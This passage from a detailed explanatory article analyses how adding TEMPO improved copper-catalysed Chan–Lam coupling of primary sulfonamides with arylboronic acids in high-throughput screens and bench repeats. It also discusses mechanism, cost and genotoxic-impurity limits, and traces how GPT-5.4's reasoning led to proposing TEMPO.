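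Basic amine groups are the clearest weakness. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that the nitrogen in B01 and B07 binds to copper and disables it, while in B02 it sits close enough to the boron to hold the copper where it is needed. The explanation for B02 is plausible. The one for B01 and B07 is less convincing, because a pyridine nitrogen usually binds copper better than a nitrogen attached to a benzene ring, and two of the three best boronic acids contain pyridine. The electron-withdrawing groups on those two weaken the binding, but perhaps not enough to explain such a large difference.

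Alternatively, copper(II) or an oxidized form of TEMPO might oxidize B01 and B07 directly, because benzene rings that carry a dialkylamino group lose electrons easily. That could also explain why TEMPO did not help with B01. A chemist could test both explanations by adding N,N-dimethylaniline, which has the amine group but no boron, to a coupling that normally works well. If the yield fell and the dimethylaniline survived, binding to copper would be the more likely cause.

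Because the team tried every sulfonamide with every boronic acid, the results could also show whether a boronic acid that works with an easy sulfonamide also works with a difficult one, a question the 2025 survey left open. The published averages for each molecule cannot show this, because B03's average would look the same whether it gave a moderate yield with all 12 sulfonamides or an excellent one with half of them.

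### More TEMPO, more product

At most copper loadings, the mean yield rose as the team added more TEMPO. The largest dose, 2 equivalents, gave the highest mean yield, so the best dose may be higher still. TEMPO helped at copper loadings from 2.5 to 10 mol%. This includes the comparison at 10 mol% copper with the same base and solvent, which the published results of the first screen lacked.

Raising the copper loading without TEMPO also increased the yield, but by much less than adding TEMPO did. Using less copper makes it easier to remove afterwards, which matters in drug manufacture.

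The yield was highest at 2 equivalents of TEMPO, a surprisingly large dose if TEMPO only takes up electrons. At two TEMPO molecules for each molecule of product, the extra 8.6 points of yield would need only about 0.17 equivalents. Even if TEMPO took up all the electrons released in forming the product and the phenol by-product, the total would be 1.1–1.3 equivalents, and in practice oxygen must take some of them.

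Competition between TEMPO and oxygen would explain this. If both can take an electron from copper(I), the share each takes depends on its concentration. At 2 equivalents, the concentration of TEMPO is 28 millimolar, while organic solvents in contact with air usually hold only about 1 millimolar of oxygen. If copper(I) reacts much faster with oxygen than with TEMPO, a large excess of TEMPO would be needed to take most of the electrons, and adding more would keep helping well beyond the stoichiometric amount.

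The pattern also differs from the oxidation of alcohols with copper and TEMPO, where a small amount of TEMPO is enough because oxygen keeps regenerating it. Janabel and Amatov (2026) explain in *Harnessing redox properties of organic persistent radicals in SET-induced transformations* that such recycling is possible because stable organic radicals can gain or lose an electron reversibly and are stable in all three states. They could therefore carry electrons back and forth as catalysts. In the sulfonamide coupling, either TEMPO is recycled slowly or the benefit depends on having a lot of it present at once.

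### Less phenol, but still more phenol than product

At 20 mol% copper, 2 equivalents of TEMPO reduced the mean estimated yield of oxidative deboronation from 37.3% to 30.2%. That is a fall of 7.1 points, or about a fifth. A by-product that Rzymkowski and colleagues call oxidative homocoupling stayed between 2.2% and 5.9%. (The name could refer to either the biaryl or the diaryl ether.)

The reaction remains wasteful even with TEMPO. Without TEMPO, the average well made more than twice as much deboronation product as sulfonamide product. With TEMPO, it still made more deboronation product (30.2%) than sulfonamide product (25.2%). The comparison between the two products is rough because it relies on calculated light absorption for each. The measured fall in deboronation is more reliable because it compares the same by-products with and without TEMPO.

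Product and deboronation together came to 53.9% without TEMPO and 55.4% with it. TEMPO also hardly changes the total if the team calculated deboronation as a share of the boronic acid instead of the sulfonamide. TEMPO therefore does not seem to make more of the boronic acid react, but more of what reacts goes to the nitrogen and less ends up as phenol.

This could happen in two ways. TEMPO might block the route to phenol, leaving more boronic acid for the coupling, or it might speed up the coupling, which would use up boronic acid before it could turn into phenol. Rzymkowski and colleagues favor the first explanation but say it needs further mechanistic work.

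Unaccounted-for boronic acid complicates the first explanation. Each well started with 129 molecules of boronic acid for every 100 of sulfonamide, and the measured amounts of coupled product and phenol account for only about half of the boronic acid. The rest may have exchanged its boron group for hydrogen (protodeboronation), added a second ring to the coupled product, or not reacted. If much of it was still intact after 18 hours, a shortage of boronic acid did not limit the yield, and protecting it would have made little difference. The team reports no figures for leftover boronic acid or for protodeboronation, which was the largest source of waste in the 2017 study by Vantourout and colleagues.

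### Three relatives of TEMPO

The team tested three compounds related to TEMPO, each at 1 equivalent with 10 mol% copper, under otherwise identical conditions. 4-Hydroxy-TEMPO and 4-oxo-TEMPO are aminoxyls with the same crowded N–O group as TEMPO. They differ from it only at the far side of the ring, where 4-hydroxy-TEMPO has an –OH group and 4-oxo-TEMPO has a double-bonded oxygen. The third compound, 1,2,2,6,6-pentamethylpiperidine (PMP), has the same ring and the same four methyl groups as TEMPO, but its nitrogen has a fifth methyl group in place of the oxygen. PMP is not a radical and cannot take up electrons as TEMPO does.

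4-Hydroxy-TEMPO gave about as much product as TEMPO, with slightly more deboronation. The other two gave clearly less product and much more deboronation.

PMP did not help the coupling. This rules out a bulky ring or a little extra amine base as a sufficient explanation, so the N–O group must matter.

4-Oxo-TEMPO is harder to explain. It is a stable radical with the same N–O group as TEMPO, and it should accept an electron and trap other radicals about as well, so it ought to do whatever TEMPO does with that group. It may have decomposed during the reaction. Its double-bonded oxygen makes the neighboring hydrogens more acidic, so potassium carbonate at 60 °C could gradually break the ring open. Warming 4-oxo-TEMPO with only the base and solvent would show whether this happens.

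Rzymkowski and colleagues compare the four additives with one another but do not discuss how 4-oxo-TEMPO and PMP performed against the same recipe with no additive. Their discussion therefore doesn't show whether 4-oxo-TEMPO was useless or only less useful than TEMPO. If 4-oxo-TEMPO outperformed that control, its result would fit the others much better.

### What TEMPO is probably doing

TEMPO most likely helps by oxidizing copper(I) back to copper(II) before oxygen does, which regenerates the catalyst with fewer side reactions. This would explain the shift from phenol to product, the benefit of a large dose, the success of 4-hydroxy-TEMPO and the failure of PMP. None of these results proves the mechanism, and the 4-oxo-TEMPO result fits it only if the base destroyed that compound.

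The benzoquinone result also fits poorly with the idea that TEMPO works by renewing copper. Like TEMPO, benzoquinone is a mild oxidant, but it lowered the yield in the first screen. The second screen included a test of whether benzoquinone harms the reaction. One set of conditions had half an equivalent of TEMPO, and another had the same amount of TEMPO plus half an equivalent of benzoquinone. If the mixture did worse than TEMPO alone, benzoquinone must interfere with the reaction, and its result in the first screen would no longer count against the idea. If the mixture did just as well, that result would count more strongly against it. The team ran both sets but does not report how they compared.

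The other three possible roles have less support:

- TEMPO might remove reactive oxygen species such as superoxide after they have formed. The screen cannot separate this from cleaner renewal of the copper, because both would reduce phenol and both would depend on the dose. The chemical objection to it, that the superoxide would become peroxide, still stands.
- TEMPO might bind to copper. If it bound tightly, the benefit should level off once there was enough TEMPO for every copper atom. At 2.5 mol% copper, a quarter of an equivalent of TEMPO is already ten molecules for each copper atom. But if it binds weakly, more TEMPO would keep helping, just as it would if TEMPO were an oxidant. PMP is a poor test of this idea because it lacks the oxygen atom through which TEMPO would probably bind.
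- TEMPO might trap radicals. The coupling evidently does not need free radicals that TEMPO can catch, since 2 equivalents of it raised the yield. TEMPO could still be trapping radicals that lead to waste, but 4-oxo-TEMPO should do that too, and nobody has reported an aryl ring attached to TEMPO in these reactions.

A few small experiments would narrow the choice. The most direct is still to run the best recipe without air. A yield well above 10% would then require TEMPO to take up electrons. The laboratory could exclude air by sealing the plates inside its argon glovebox instead of outside it. The chemists could then measure how much TEMPO had turned into its N–OH form.

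That experiment would show whether TEMPO can regenerate the copper, but not whether this is why it helps in air. To test this, a chemist could leave out the sulfonamide and stir the boronic acid with copper(I) acetate in air, with and without TEMPO. If less phenol formed with TEMPO, the additive would be directly blocking phenol formation. If the amount of phenol stayed the same, TEMPO more likely works by speeding up the coupling.

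Following one coupling over time, with and without TEMPO, would also be informative. If TEMPO speeds up the coupling, the difference should appear in the first hour or two. If it mainly protects the boronic acid, the two reactions should start at a similar rate and diverge later, as the one without TEMPO runs out of boronic acid.

The team could test binding by adding the N–OH form of TEMPO under argon. This form has nearly the same shape as TEMPO but has already gained an electron, so any benefit could not come from accepting another. A stable radical from a different chemical family, such as those that Janabel and Amatov review, would test the opposite case, an additive that accepts electrons but has no N–O group.

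### The best earlier protocol

The 16.6% baseline is the right comparison for measuring TEMPO's effect, because only the TEMPO differs. It does not show whether the TEMPO recipe is better than the best existing method, the 2025 protocol of Gandhi and colleagues, which gave good to high yields for nearly all of their sulfonamides.

Rzymkowski and colleagues used the survey to choose their starting conditions but did not run its final protocol. Their two sets with potassium tert-butoxide in butanol came closest to it.

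| | 2025 protocol | Butanol variant | Best TEMPO recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper(II) acetate | 20 mol% | 20 mol% | 20 mol% |
| Base (2 equivalents) | potassium tert-butoxide | potassium tert-butoxide | potassium carbonate |
| Main solvent | ethanol | butanol with DMA | diglyme with DMA |
| Added water per sulfonamide | 10 molecules | about 400 molecules | none |
| Gas | oxygen | air | air |
| Sulfonamide concentration | 100 millimolar | 14 millimolar | 14 millimolar |
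| TEMPO | none | none or 0.25 equivalents | 2 equivalents |

The butanol variant differs from the 2025 protocol in almost everything except the copper and the base. It used forty times as much water as the original, which could matter a great deal because water can supply the oxygen atom in the phenol. Its TEMPO dose was only an eighth of the best one. The article gives no yields for either set. Even if it did, readers could conclude little about the protocol itself from a poor result, or about a full dose of TEMPO from a small benefit.

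The 25.2% average with TEMPO can't be fairly compared with the high yields in the 2025 article either. Gandhi and colleagues varied the sulfonamide but mostly used one boronic acid that reacts well, 4-methoxyphenylboronic acid, and worked in flasks at a much higher concentration. The TEMPO average includes boronic acids that barely react, such as B01 and B07, and very small reactions tend to give lower yields. The same molecules might give much higher yields under the TEMPO recipe in a flask, or much lower yields under the 2025 protocol in a tiny well.

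The baseline may be weak even among recipes with potassium carbonate. Neither of the 2026 screens used 1,2-dichloroethane, the solvent in which potassium carbonate had worked best in the survey. TEMPO may mostly compensate for a shortcoming of diglyme, and it might help less in a better solvent.

The TEMPO recipe has room to improve. Starting from 1 equivalent of TEMPO and 10 mol% copper, the team found signs that potassium phosphate works better than potassium carbonate, and butanol better than diglyme, but left both changes for later work. The best recipe therefore uses the best doses of copper and TEMPO, but its base and solvent may not be optimal.

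The two methods might also suit different molecules. The TEMPO recipe should be mild enough for esters, which the strong base in the 2025 protocol can split. But potassium carbonate allowed more diarylation in the survey. Although Rzymkowski and colleagues designed the screen partly to capture the balance between adding one ring and adding two, they do not report how much diarylation occurred. A chemist with a fragile sulfonamide would need that number to choose between the methods.

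A fair test would run the 2025 protocol and the TEMPO recipe on the same 96 pairs, each with and without TEMPO. That would take 384 reactions, less than 4% of the number the project had already run. The 2025 protocol would need an oxygen atmosphere, and ideally the TEMPO recipe would be run under oxygen too. Until someone does this test, the evidence supports adding TEMPO to a potassium carbonate recipe in air, but not replacing the 2025 protocol with that recipe.

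### 4-Hydroxy-TEMPO: cost, removal and safety

With two equivalents of TEMPO and the average yield of 25.2%, making 1 kilogram of the bromo-fluoro product described earlier would take almost 4 kilograms of TEMPO. This hardly matters to someone making 15 milligrams, but a manufacturer would have to pay for the TEMPO and then remove it.

4-Hydroxy-TEMPO (TEMPOL) could help with both. The plastics industry already uses it in bulk, and Rzymkowski and colleagues describe it as substantially cheaper than TEMPO, depending on the scale. Its –OH group also makes it about 170 times as soluble in water. Sigma-Aldrich lists a solubility of 1,670 grams per litre for 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, compared with 9.7 grams per litre for TEMPO on its data page *2,2,6,6-Tetramethylpiperidine-1-oxyl (free radical)*. A chemist could therefore wash most of the 4-hydroxy-TEMPO out with water while the product stays in an organic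 solvent.

The team has not yet shown this in practice. It used TEMPO in all its flask reactions and tested 4-hydroxy-TEMPO only in the tiny wells, at 1 equivalent with 10 mol% copper. Nobody has reported how 4-hydroxy-TEMPO performs at the best dose, or how much remains in the product after washing. Some will always remain, because it also dissolves in organic solvents and each wash removes only part of it.

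Even traces of TEMPO in a medicine can be a problem, because it may damage DNA. *Determination and control of TEMPO, a potentially genotoxic free radical reagent* (Sluggett and Strohmeyer, 2011) deals with this risk for TEMPO left over from the synthesis of filibuvir, an experimental antiviral drug. *Development of an LC-MS method for ultra trace-level determination* (Pennington, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to detect extremely small amounts of it in drug ingredients, for the same reason. The risk weakens one argument for the coupling over the classical route, that the coupling avoids genotoxic starting materials.

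The international guideline ICH M7 sets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for a mutagenic impurity in a medicine that people take for life. For a drug with a daily dose of 100 milligrams, that is 15 milligrams of impurity per kilogram of drug. If the limit applied to TEMPO, a manufacturer who used 4 kilograms of it to make 1 kilogram of drug would have to remove all but about one part in 250,000. Several purification steps can achieve this, but a few washes with water would not be enough. Manufacturers already use TEMPO to make some drugs. Removing it would be easier if the coupling came early in the synthesis, because each later step gives another chance to remove the residue.

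It is uncertain whether the same concern applies to 4-hydroxy-TEMPO. Sigma-Aldrich lists the swallowed dose that kills half of a group of rats as 1,053 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which makes the compound moderately toxic, but this figure measures short-term poisoning, not damage to DNA. Because 4-hydroxy-TEMPO and TEMPO share the same reactive N–O group, a cautious manufacturer would treat 4-hydroxy-TEMPO as potentially genotoxic until tests showed otherwise. The manufacturer would still need to remove it from the product, but it is cheaper than TEMPO and easier to wash out.

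## Reactions repeated by hand: fourteen pairs at bench scale

Both screens used reactions of about half a drop, and a recipe that works only on that scale is of little use to a chemist. Molecule.one's chemists therefore reacted 14 pairs of starting materials by hand in glass vials, each with and without TEMPO. Adding TEMPO gave more product for 11 of the pairs.

### From half a drop to a teaspoonful

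Results from very small reactions can be misleading. A small amount of liquid has a large surface area relative to its volume, so solvent can evaporate quickly. Pipetting errors are proportionally larger, and shaking a plate may mix the undissolved base less thoroughly than a stirrer does. An apparent benefit could depend on any of these effects and disappear in a flask. OpenAI gives this as a reason for the repeats and adds that chemists customarily make this check before publishing in a journal.

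The vials also allowed a better check of what the reaction had made. A mass spectrometer cannot easily distinguish two molecules built from the same atoms in different arrangements, but NMR usually can. Rzymkowski and colleagues purified the products of the first four pairs and recorded their NMR spectra. Each spectrum has a signal for a single N–H hydrogen, as expected if the nitrogen has gained one ring and kept its other hydrogen.

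Each vial held 0.225 millimoles of sulfonamide, about 560 times as much as a well, in 5.4 millilitres of liquid. The boronic acid, base, solvent, temperature and reaction time matched the best recipes from the screens. The concentration was 42 millimolar, three times that in the screens and closer to what chemists normally use. A magnetic bar stirred the mixture, and a needle through the cap let in air.

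### Four pairs that had done well in the screen

For the first set, the chemists chose four pairs that had given relatively high yields with TEMPO in the first screen, each with a different sulfonamide and a different boronic acid. They compared that screen's best recipe with TEMPO (1 equivalent of TEMPO and 10 mol% copper) to its best recipe without TEMPO (40 mol% copper).

The comparison therefore shows which recipe works better but does not isolate the effect of TEMPO. The difference in copper probably put the TEMPO reactions at a disadvantage, because extra copper had raised the average yield of the controls.

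In each name in the table, the group in brackets after the N is the ring that came from the boronic acid. In pair 3, that ring is "phenyl", without brackets.

| Pair | Product | Yield with 40 mol% copper alone | Yield with 10 mol% copper and TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-bromo-N-(2-fluoropyridin-4-yl)benzenesulfonamide | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 4-nitro-N-[6-(trifluoromethyl)pyridin-3-yl]benzenesulfonamide | 27% | 59% |
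| 3 | 4-bromo-3-fluoro-N-phenylbenzenesulfonamide | 49% | 42% |
| 4 | 5-bromo-N-(6-chloropyridin-3-yl)thiophene-2-sulfonamide | 36% | 99% |

These yields are much more reliable than the estimates from the screens. The chemists mixed weighed portions of each purified product and a reference compound, then compared their NMR signals. Each signal is proportional to the number of hydrogen atoms that produce it, so the measurement does not depend on how strongly the product absorbs light. The yields exclude product lost during purification, so the reactions may have produced slightly more than the table shows.

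The average yield rose from 31% to 58%. For pair 4, the amount of product rose from about 29 to about 79 milligrams. Three of the four products kept a bromine atom, which is available for later steps.

The yield in pair 3 was seven points lower with TEMPO, but the control had four times as much copper. Per copper atom, the TEMPO reaction made more than three times as much product. The difference in yield could also be chance, because each reaction was run only once.

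The 58% average is a poor guide to how TEMPO would perform on a typical pair. The same recipe averaged 19.6% across all 96 pairs in the first screen. Easier molecules, a higher concentration and the larger scale could all have contributed to the difference, but the results do not show how much each contributed. The chemists selected pairs for a high yield with TEMPO, not for a large gain over the control. This did not guarantee a gain, but it favored pairs that TEMPO helps. It also left out the pairs that reacted poorly in the screen, which are the ones a chemist most needs help with.

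### What the yields imply about copper and oxygen

The 99% yield shows that TEMPO was not the only oxidant. Making that much product releases almost two electrons per molecule of sulfonamide, and one equivalent of TEMPO can take up only one. Oxygen must have taken most of the rest, either directly from the copper or by regenerating the TEMPO.

The control for pair 1 contained 40 mol% copper, enough for a 20% yield without any renewal of the copper, but it gave only 10%. Slow renewal therefore cannot by itself explain the low yield. Side reactions may have used up the copper or the boronic acid, or the coupling itself may have been slow. The reaction with TEMPO used a quarter as much copper and gave more than three times the yield, which fits the evidence from the screens that TEMPO directs more of the boronic acid toward the product.

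The needle may not have supplied plenty of oxygen. The air above the liquid in a half-full 10-millilitre vial contains about 0.04 millimoles of oxygen, while converting all the sulfonamide takes at least 0.11. A typical needle, 4 centimetres long and half a millimetre wide inside, would let in roughly another 0.06 millimoles by diffusion over 18 hours. The total is barely enough, even before counting the oxygen used in forming by-products.

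The vials may therefore have had less oxygen per molecule of substrate than the sealed plates, and TEMPO could have raised yields simply by acting as an extra oxidant. A shortage of oxygen is less likely to have limited the controls with very low yields, unless side reactions used most of it.

### Ten boronic acids at equal copper

The second set is a better test of TEMPO itself, because both reactions in each pair contained 20 mol% copper. The chemists chose ten boronic acids with a range of electronic properties and ring types, and reacted each with one of two sulfonamides. Nine of the boronic acids had not appeared in either screen, so this set also tested whether the benefit extended to new molecules.

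For these pairs, Rzymkowski and colleagues report only the size of the product's peak in the crude mixture divided by that of the caffeine standard. They did not measure NMR yields. The table continues the numbering from the first set.

| Pair | Boronic acid | Ratio without TEMPO | Ratio with TEMPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | electron-poor | 0.79 | 2.17 | 2.7 times |
| 6 | electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.23 | 1.6 times |
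| 7 | electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.57 | 1.8 times |
| 8 | electron-rich | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.9 times |
| 9 | electron-rich | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.2 times |
| 10 | electron-poor | 1.03 | 2.17 | 2.1 times |
| 11 | electron-poor | 1.30 | 3.85 | 3.0 times |
| 12 | electron-poor | 0.42 | 7.69 | 18 times |
| 13 | electron-rich | 7.14 | 12.50 | 1.8 times |
| 14 | electron-poor | 1.69 | 3.57 | 2.1 times |

Eight of the ten pairs improved. Rzymkowski and colleagues describe the average gain as roughly twofold, which matches the median of those eight. The mean is about fourfold because pair 12 raises it.

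All seven electron-poor boronic acids and one of the three electron-rich ones gave more product with TEMPO. The first set follows the same pattern, since pairs 1, 2 and 4, which have electron-poor pyridine rings, all improved, while pair 3, which has a plain benzene ring, did not. Altogether, TEMPO helped all ten pairs with an electron-poor boronic acid and only one of the other four. If the three failures had been distributed at random among the 14 pairs, the chance of all three falling in that group of four would have been about 1 in 90.

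Electron-poor boronic acids also gained the most in the second screen, so a chemist using one has good reason to try TEMPO. For an electron-rich one, it makes sense to run a small test without TEMPO alongside, since pair 9 lost about three-quarters of its product.

### Eleven improved and eight more than doubled

The headline figures combine the two sets:

| | Pairs | Improved | More than doubled |
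|---|---|---|---|
| First set, unequal copper | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second set, equal copper | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 8 |

A chart caption in Buntz lists the failures as P03, P08 and P09, which match pairs 3, 8 and 9 here.

If TEMPO made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of 14 would improve only about 3% of the time. Together with the screens, that makes a real benefit very likely, but the share of pairs that would benefit is much less certain. In the second set alone, eight of ten pairs improved, which is compatible with a true share from about half to more than nine-tenths.

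The figure for doubling is also less certain than the figure for improvement, because pairs 10 and 14 count as doubled with gains of only 2.1 times. The first set, which has both kinds of measurement, shows how far off the peak ratios can be. For pair 2, the ratio rose from 2.26 to 7.21, a factor of 3.2, but the NMR yield rose by a factor of only 2.2. Some of that gap may come from losing different amounts of product during purification. An error half that size could move pairs 10 and 14 below twofold, though both would still count as improved.

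Byrski seems to have mixed the two kinds of experiment when he described the results to xyz.pl. He said that the average yield was higher for 80% of the substrates tested and more than doubled for more than half of them. The 80% figure matches the screen, which counted individual boronic acids and sulfonamides, while the claim about doubling matches the reactions run by hand, in which the yield more than doubled for eight of the 14 pairs.

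### Why a large ratio can mean a modest yield

A reaction that starts with a very low yield can improve by a large factor and still have a low yield. For pair 1, the peak ratio rose nearly fourfold, but the final yield was only 33%. An increase in yield from 1% to 10% would be a tenfold improvement, but 90% of the sulfonamide would still not end up as product.

The eighteenfold gain for pair 12 must be such a case. Yields cannot exceed 100%, so the yield without TEMPO was at most about 5.5%. The yield with TEMPO could have been anywhere from modest to nearly complete. This is an impressive improvement for a reaction that had barely worked, but it does not suggest that TEMPO would multiply an ordinary yield by 18.

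The ratio also can't be read directly as a yield, because some products absorb more light than others. In the first set, one unit of ratio corresponded to between 8 and 20 percentage points of NMR yield. If the second set used the same amount of standard and its products absorb within the same range, the ratio of 2.17 for pairs 5 and 10 corresponds to a yield between about 18% and 43%. Both pairs count as having more than doubled, but a chemist could be satisfied with a yield of 43% and disappointed with one of 18%.

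For the same reason, the ratios cannot be used to rank the boronic acids. Pair 13 has the highest ratio in the table, but that may be because its product absorbs more light than the others.

### Single runs

Rzymkowski and colleagues ran each pair once with each recipe. The lack of repeats matters little for the overall pattern, which rests on 28 reactions, but it makes the results for individual pairs less certain. The change for pair 8, from 0.51 to 0.46, is small enough that a second run might reverse it, which would raise the count to 12 of 14.

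The most extreme results are the most worth repeating. Every ratio above 1 in the second set is the reciprocal of a number with two decimal places; for example, 12.50 is 1 ÷ 0.08 and 7.69 is 1 ÷ 0.13. The team probably divided the standard by the product first and then inverted the results. The ratio for pair 9 with TEMPO is 0.13. If someone forgot to invert it, the correct ratio would be 7.69, and the worst failure in the set would become one of its largest gains. Nothing else points to such a slip, and the match may well be a coincidence, but running pair 9 again would settle the question.

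### One equivalent of TEMPO or two?

For the second set, the notes to the preprint's table of results give 2 equivalents of TEMPO, which would weigh about 70 milligrams. The written procedure in the supporting information gives 1 equivalent, also stated as 0.225 millimoles and 35.2 milligrams. Those three figures agree with one another, so this is not a simple misprint.

The larger dose seems more likely. The first screen had not tried TEMPO with 20 mol% copper in this mixture of base and solvent, and the second found that 20 mol% copper and 2 equivalents of TEMPO worked best. The chemists probably took both amounts from that result. The written procedure for the second set also matches the first almost word for word, so someone may have copied it and updated the amount of copper but not the amount of TEMPO.

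The conclusion that TEMPO helped holds whichever dose the chemists used, because the controls contained none, but the dose determines which recipe they tested. If they used 2 equivalents, they confirmed on ten pairs the best recipe from the screens. If they used 1, nobody has reported running that recipe outside a plastic plate, and the gains in the second set came from half the recommended dose. The first set did not test the recipe either, because it used 1 equivalent and less copper. Anyone repeating the work should try both doses, which takes only one extra vial per pair.

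### Since June 2026

By early December 2026, no journal version of the paper had appeared, no other laboratory had reported repeating the reactions, and no drug programme had publicly described using the recipe. The list of papers on Molecule.one's website, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, doesn't include a journal version. The company scheduled talks about the project in Gothenburg, Amsterdam and Warsaw for November 2026, and another in San Diego for early 2027. On 30 November it announced a newer project with Google DeepMind on a different reaction, which forms carbon–carbon bonds.

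The lack of a journal version after less than six months means little, since peer review and revision often take that long. The lack of a reported replication is slightly more informative, because the experiment is easy. Molecule.one bought its starting materials from commercial suppliers, and a chemist with ordinary equipment could repeat one of the pairs in a few days. But chemists seldom publish a simple repeat of someone else's reaction, and drug companies rarely disclose how they make their early compounds. Some chemists may have tried TEMPO without reporting it, whether or not it worked.

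OpenAI describes reproduction by independent laboratories as a stronger test than the expert reviews the preprint has received. Pairs 4 and 12 would be good to repeat first because they showed the largest gains in their sets. Running each pair three times with equal amounts of copper, under both air and pure oxygen, and measuring the yields by NMR would show whether the gains are repeatable and how much of them a better oxygen supply could produce without TEMPO.

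## The model's reasoning and the chemists' judgement: why TEMPO was a surprise

TEMPO was among the first oxidants tried in the Chan–Lam coupling, 25 years before GPT-5.4 proposed it. This history makes it less clear why the idea surprised chemists in 2026 and how much of the result was new.

### TEMPO in 2001

In the first Chan–Lam reactions, in 1998, chemists used one or two copper atoms for every molecule of the nitrogen partner. To use less copper, they needed a good oxidant, and Patrick Lam's group looked for one. *Copper-catalyzed general CN and CO bond cross-coupling with arylboronic acid* (Vincent, Clark and colleagues, 2001) reported two combinations that worked with a catalytic amount of copper. Both used copper(II) acetate, the first with oxygen and the second with TEMPO in air. The second is close to the 2026 recipe.

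According to Rzymkowski and colleagues, TEMPO outperformed oxygen only occasionally in the 2001 work, which covered only a few examples from any one class of nitrogen or oxygen compound. Air is free and leaves no additive to remove, so chemists had little reason to prefer TEMPO.

In their 2019 review, West and colleagues still name TEMPO as one of five oxidants for the reaction, along with air, pure oxygen, pyridine N-oxide and di-tert-butyl peroxide. They describe air as by far the most common, and say that solid oxidants such as TEMPO may help in certain cases but add cost and complexity. Lam later gave TEMPO little prominence. In *Advances in Carbon–Element Bond Construction under Chan–Lam Cross-Coupling Conditions*, Vijayan, Rao and Lam (2021) introduce the early catalytic methods with recipes from five other groups and leave out the TEMPO one. Their review mostly covers work from 2010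 onward, so the omission is hardly a judgement on TEMPO, but it suggests that the 2001 recipe was getting little attention by then.

Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies in which chemists deliberately used TEMPO or a relative of it to develop a Chan–Lam method. In 2016, Bao and Tranmer ran the reaction in continuous flow over solid copper. In 2025, Li, Han and Zhang joined arylboronic acids to 2-aminopyridines, using as the oxidant 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, the cheaper relative that did well in the second screen. The count may be slightly low, because West and colleagues cite two more papers, from 2003 and 2005, for solid oxidants without saying which oxidant each used. Most chemists who wanted an alternative to air chose bulky organic peroxides.

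Chemists also had reasons not to think of TEMPO as a reagent for making product. As Jastrzębski points out, they know it in Chan–Lam chemistry mainly as a test for radicals, and few people would look for a promoter among compounds they add to stop a reaction. Chemists also generally do not take forward manufacturing processes that use stoichiometric amounts of TEMPO, according to the reagent guide from ACS GCIPR, a green-chemistry group of drug companies. The guide is more favorable to catalytic amounts.

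The choice of test molecules may also have hidden the benefit. Many of the examples in the 1998 papers used p-tolylboronic acid, which is slightly electron-rich, whereas TEMPO helped electron-poor boronic acids most in 2026. If the 2001 tests mostly used similar molecules, they would have missed the cases where TEMPO is most useful. Vijayan and colleagues describe electron-poor boronic acids as poor partners because copper(II) is hard to oxidize while it carries an electron-poor ring. If TEMPO can take an electron from the copper at that stage, as a second copper atom normally does, it should help these boronic acids most. That could also explain the 2026 pattern, but nobody has tested it.

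### From green solvents to primary sulfonamides

The evidence for how GPT-5.4 arrived at TEMPO is OpenAI's 9,574-word rewritten record of the model's reasoning. The chemists had set the broad goal of improving the Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. The model began by looking for a version with less copper, no added ligand, a solvent that was water-based or slow to evaporate, and air as the oxidant, so it was not initially looking for a new oxidant.

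The model's first idea was a deep eutectic solvent, a pair of solids that melt when mixed. Chemists had already run the coupling in one such solvent, made from choline acetate and urea, but they needed 20 mol% copper and a strong base, and some amines reacted poorly. The model then moved on to boric acid, the by-product that forms when the ring leaves the boron. A computational study suggested that boric acid might stabilize the copper and help renew it, so the model planned to add extra boric acid to couplings of 50 boronic acids with 10 ordinary amines.

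GPT-5.4 had set sulfonamides aside because it predicted that they would make the products harder to identify. It returned to them after it rated the plan for ordinary amines too weak, since other chemists had already published base-free methods for those amines. Primary sulfonamides offered a clearer gap in the literature, where Gandhi and colleagues had found only 19 earlier examples. Identifying the products also turned out to be manageable. A product with two rings is heavier than a product with one, so a mass spectrometer can tell them apart and the laboratory could measure diarylation directly.

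The first phase ended with a plan to combine boric acid with fluoride salts, mostly at 1 mol% copper and always in air, with no added oxidant. GPT-5.4 had found the class of molecules by itself, but it had not yet proposed the kind of additive the project became known for.

### TEMPO comes and goes

The chemists then asked for different reaction conditions with the same molecules. In the second phase, the model drew up nine plans, one after another, each for 500 pairs of molecules under ten sets of conditions.

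| Plan | Main subject | Use of TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ligands, with some oxidants | with one ligand |
| 2 | copper salts and added acetate | none |
| 3 | ligands again | none |
| 4 | oxidants | one of seven oxidants |
| 5 | diols that bind the boronic acid | none |
| 6 | ligands with two or three binding atoms | none |
| 7 | bases and their metal ions | none |
| 8 | ligands, with and without TEMPO | with each of four ligands |
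| 9 | oxidants at low copper | none |

In the first of these plans, the model called TEMPO an "uncertain mechanistic probe", meaning that either result would be informative. TEMPO might help to renew the copper, or it might trap radicals and stop the reaction. In the third plan, the model considered the direct precedent for TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling weak. By the eighth, it had found an older example with copper(II) acetate and TEMPO, probably the 2001 work, and took this as a sign that the combination was feasible. GPT-5.4 was therefore already considering TEMPO for other reasons when it came across the old recipe.

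The model then dropped TEMPO from its ninth plan. Its reasoning was that another study of ligands and radical mediators would overlap with its earlier ones, and that comparing oxidants at low copper was a cleaner question. The plan used NMO, benzoquinone, Selectfluor, hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and ammonium persulfate. It closed the second phase, and a laboratory that followed it exactly would not have tested TEMPO.

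Before the third phase, the chemists asked the model only for small improvements that kept the design's basic structure. Its first revision still left TEMPO out. In the next, the model judged that hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and persulfate would all give much the same information about harsh oxidation, so it removed hydrogen peroxide, which can release gas and oxidize the solvent, and Oxone, which would add a lot of salt. While making these changes, it brought back TEMPO and added another peroxide. It still described TEMPO as deliberately ambiguous.

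Jastrzębski calls the process "engineered serendipity". He thinks the model could keep a doubtful candidate like TEMPO because many experiments were available, and that it would probably have dropped TEMPO if they had been scarce. The plans support his view. Six of the 53 sets of conditions in the first screen contained TEMPO, but only three of the nine second-phase plans, which had room for ten sets each, included it.

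He also credits the idea to "cross-pollination" between TEMPO's use in other oxidations and its use as a test for radicals. The record supports this too, because the model's reasoning includes both uses. But it also includes the direct precedent, so the idea depended less on connecting separate fields than the term suggests.

### The last plan and the actual screen

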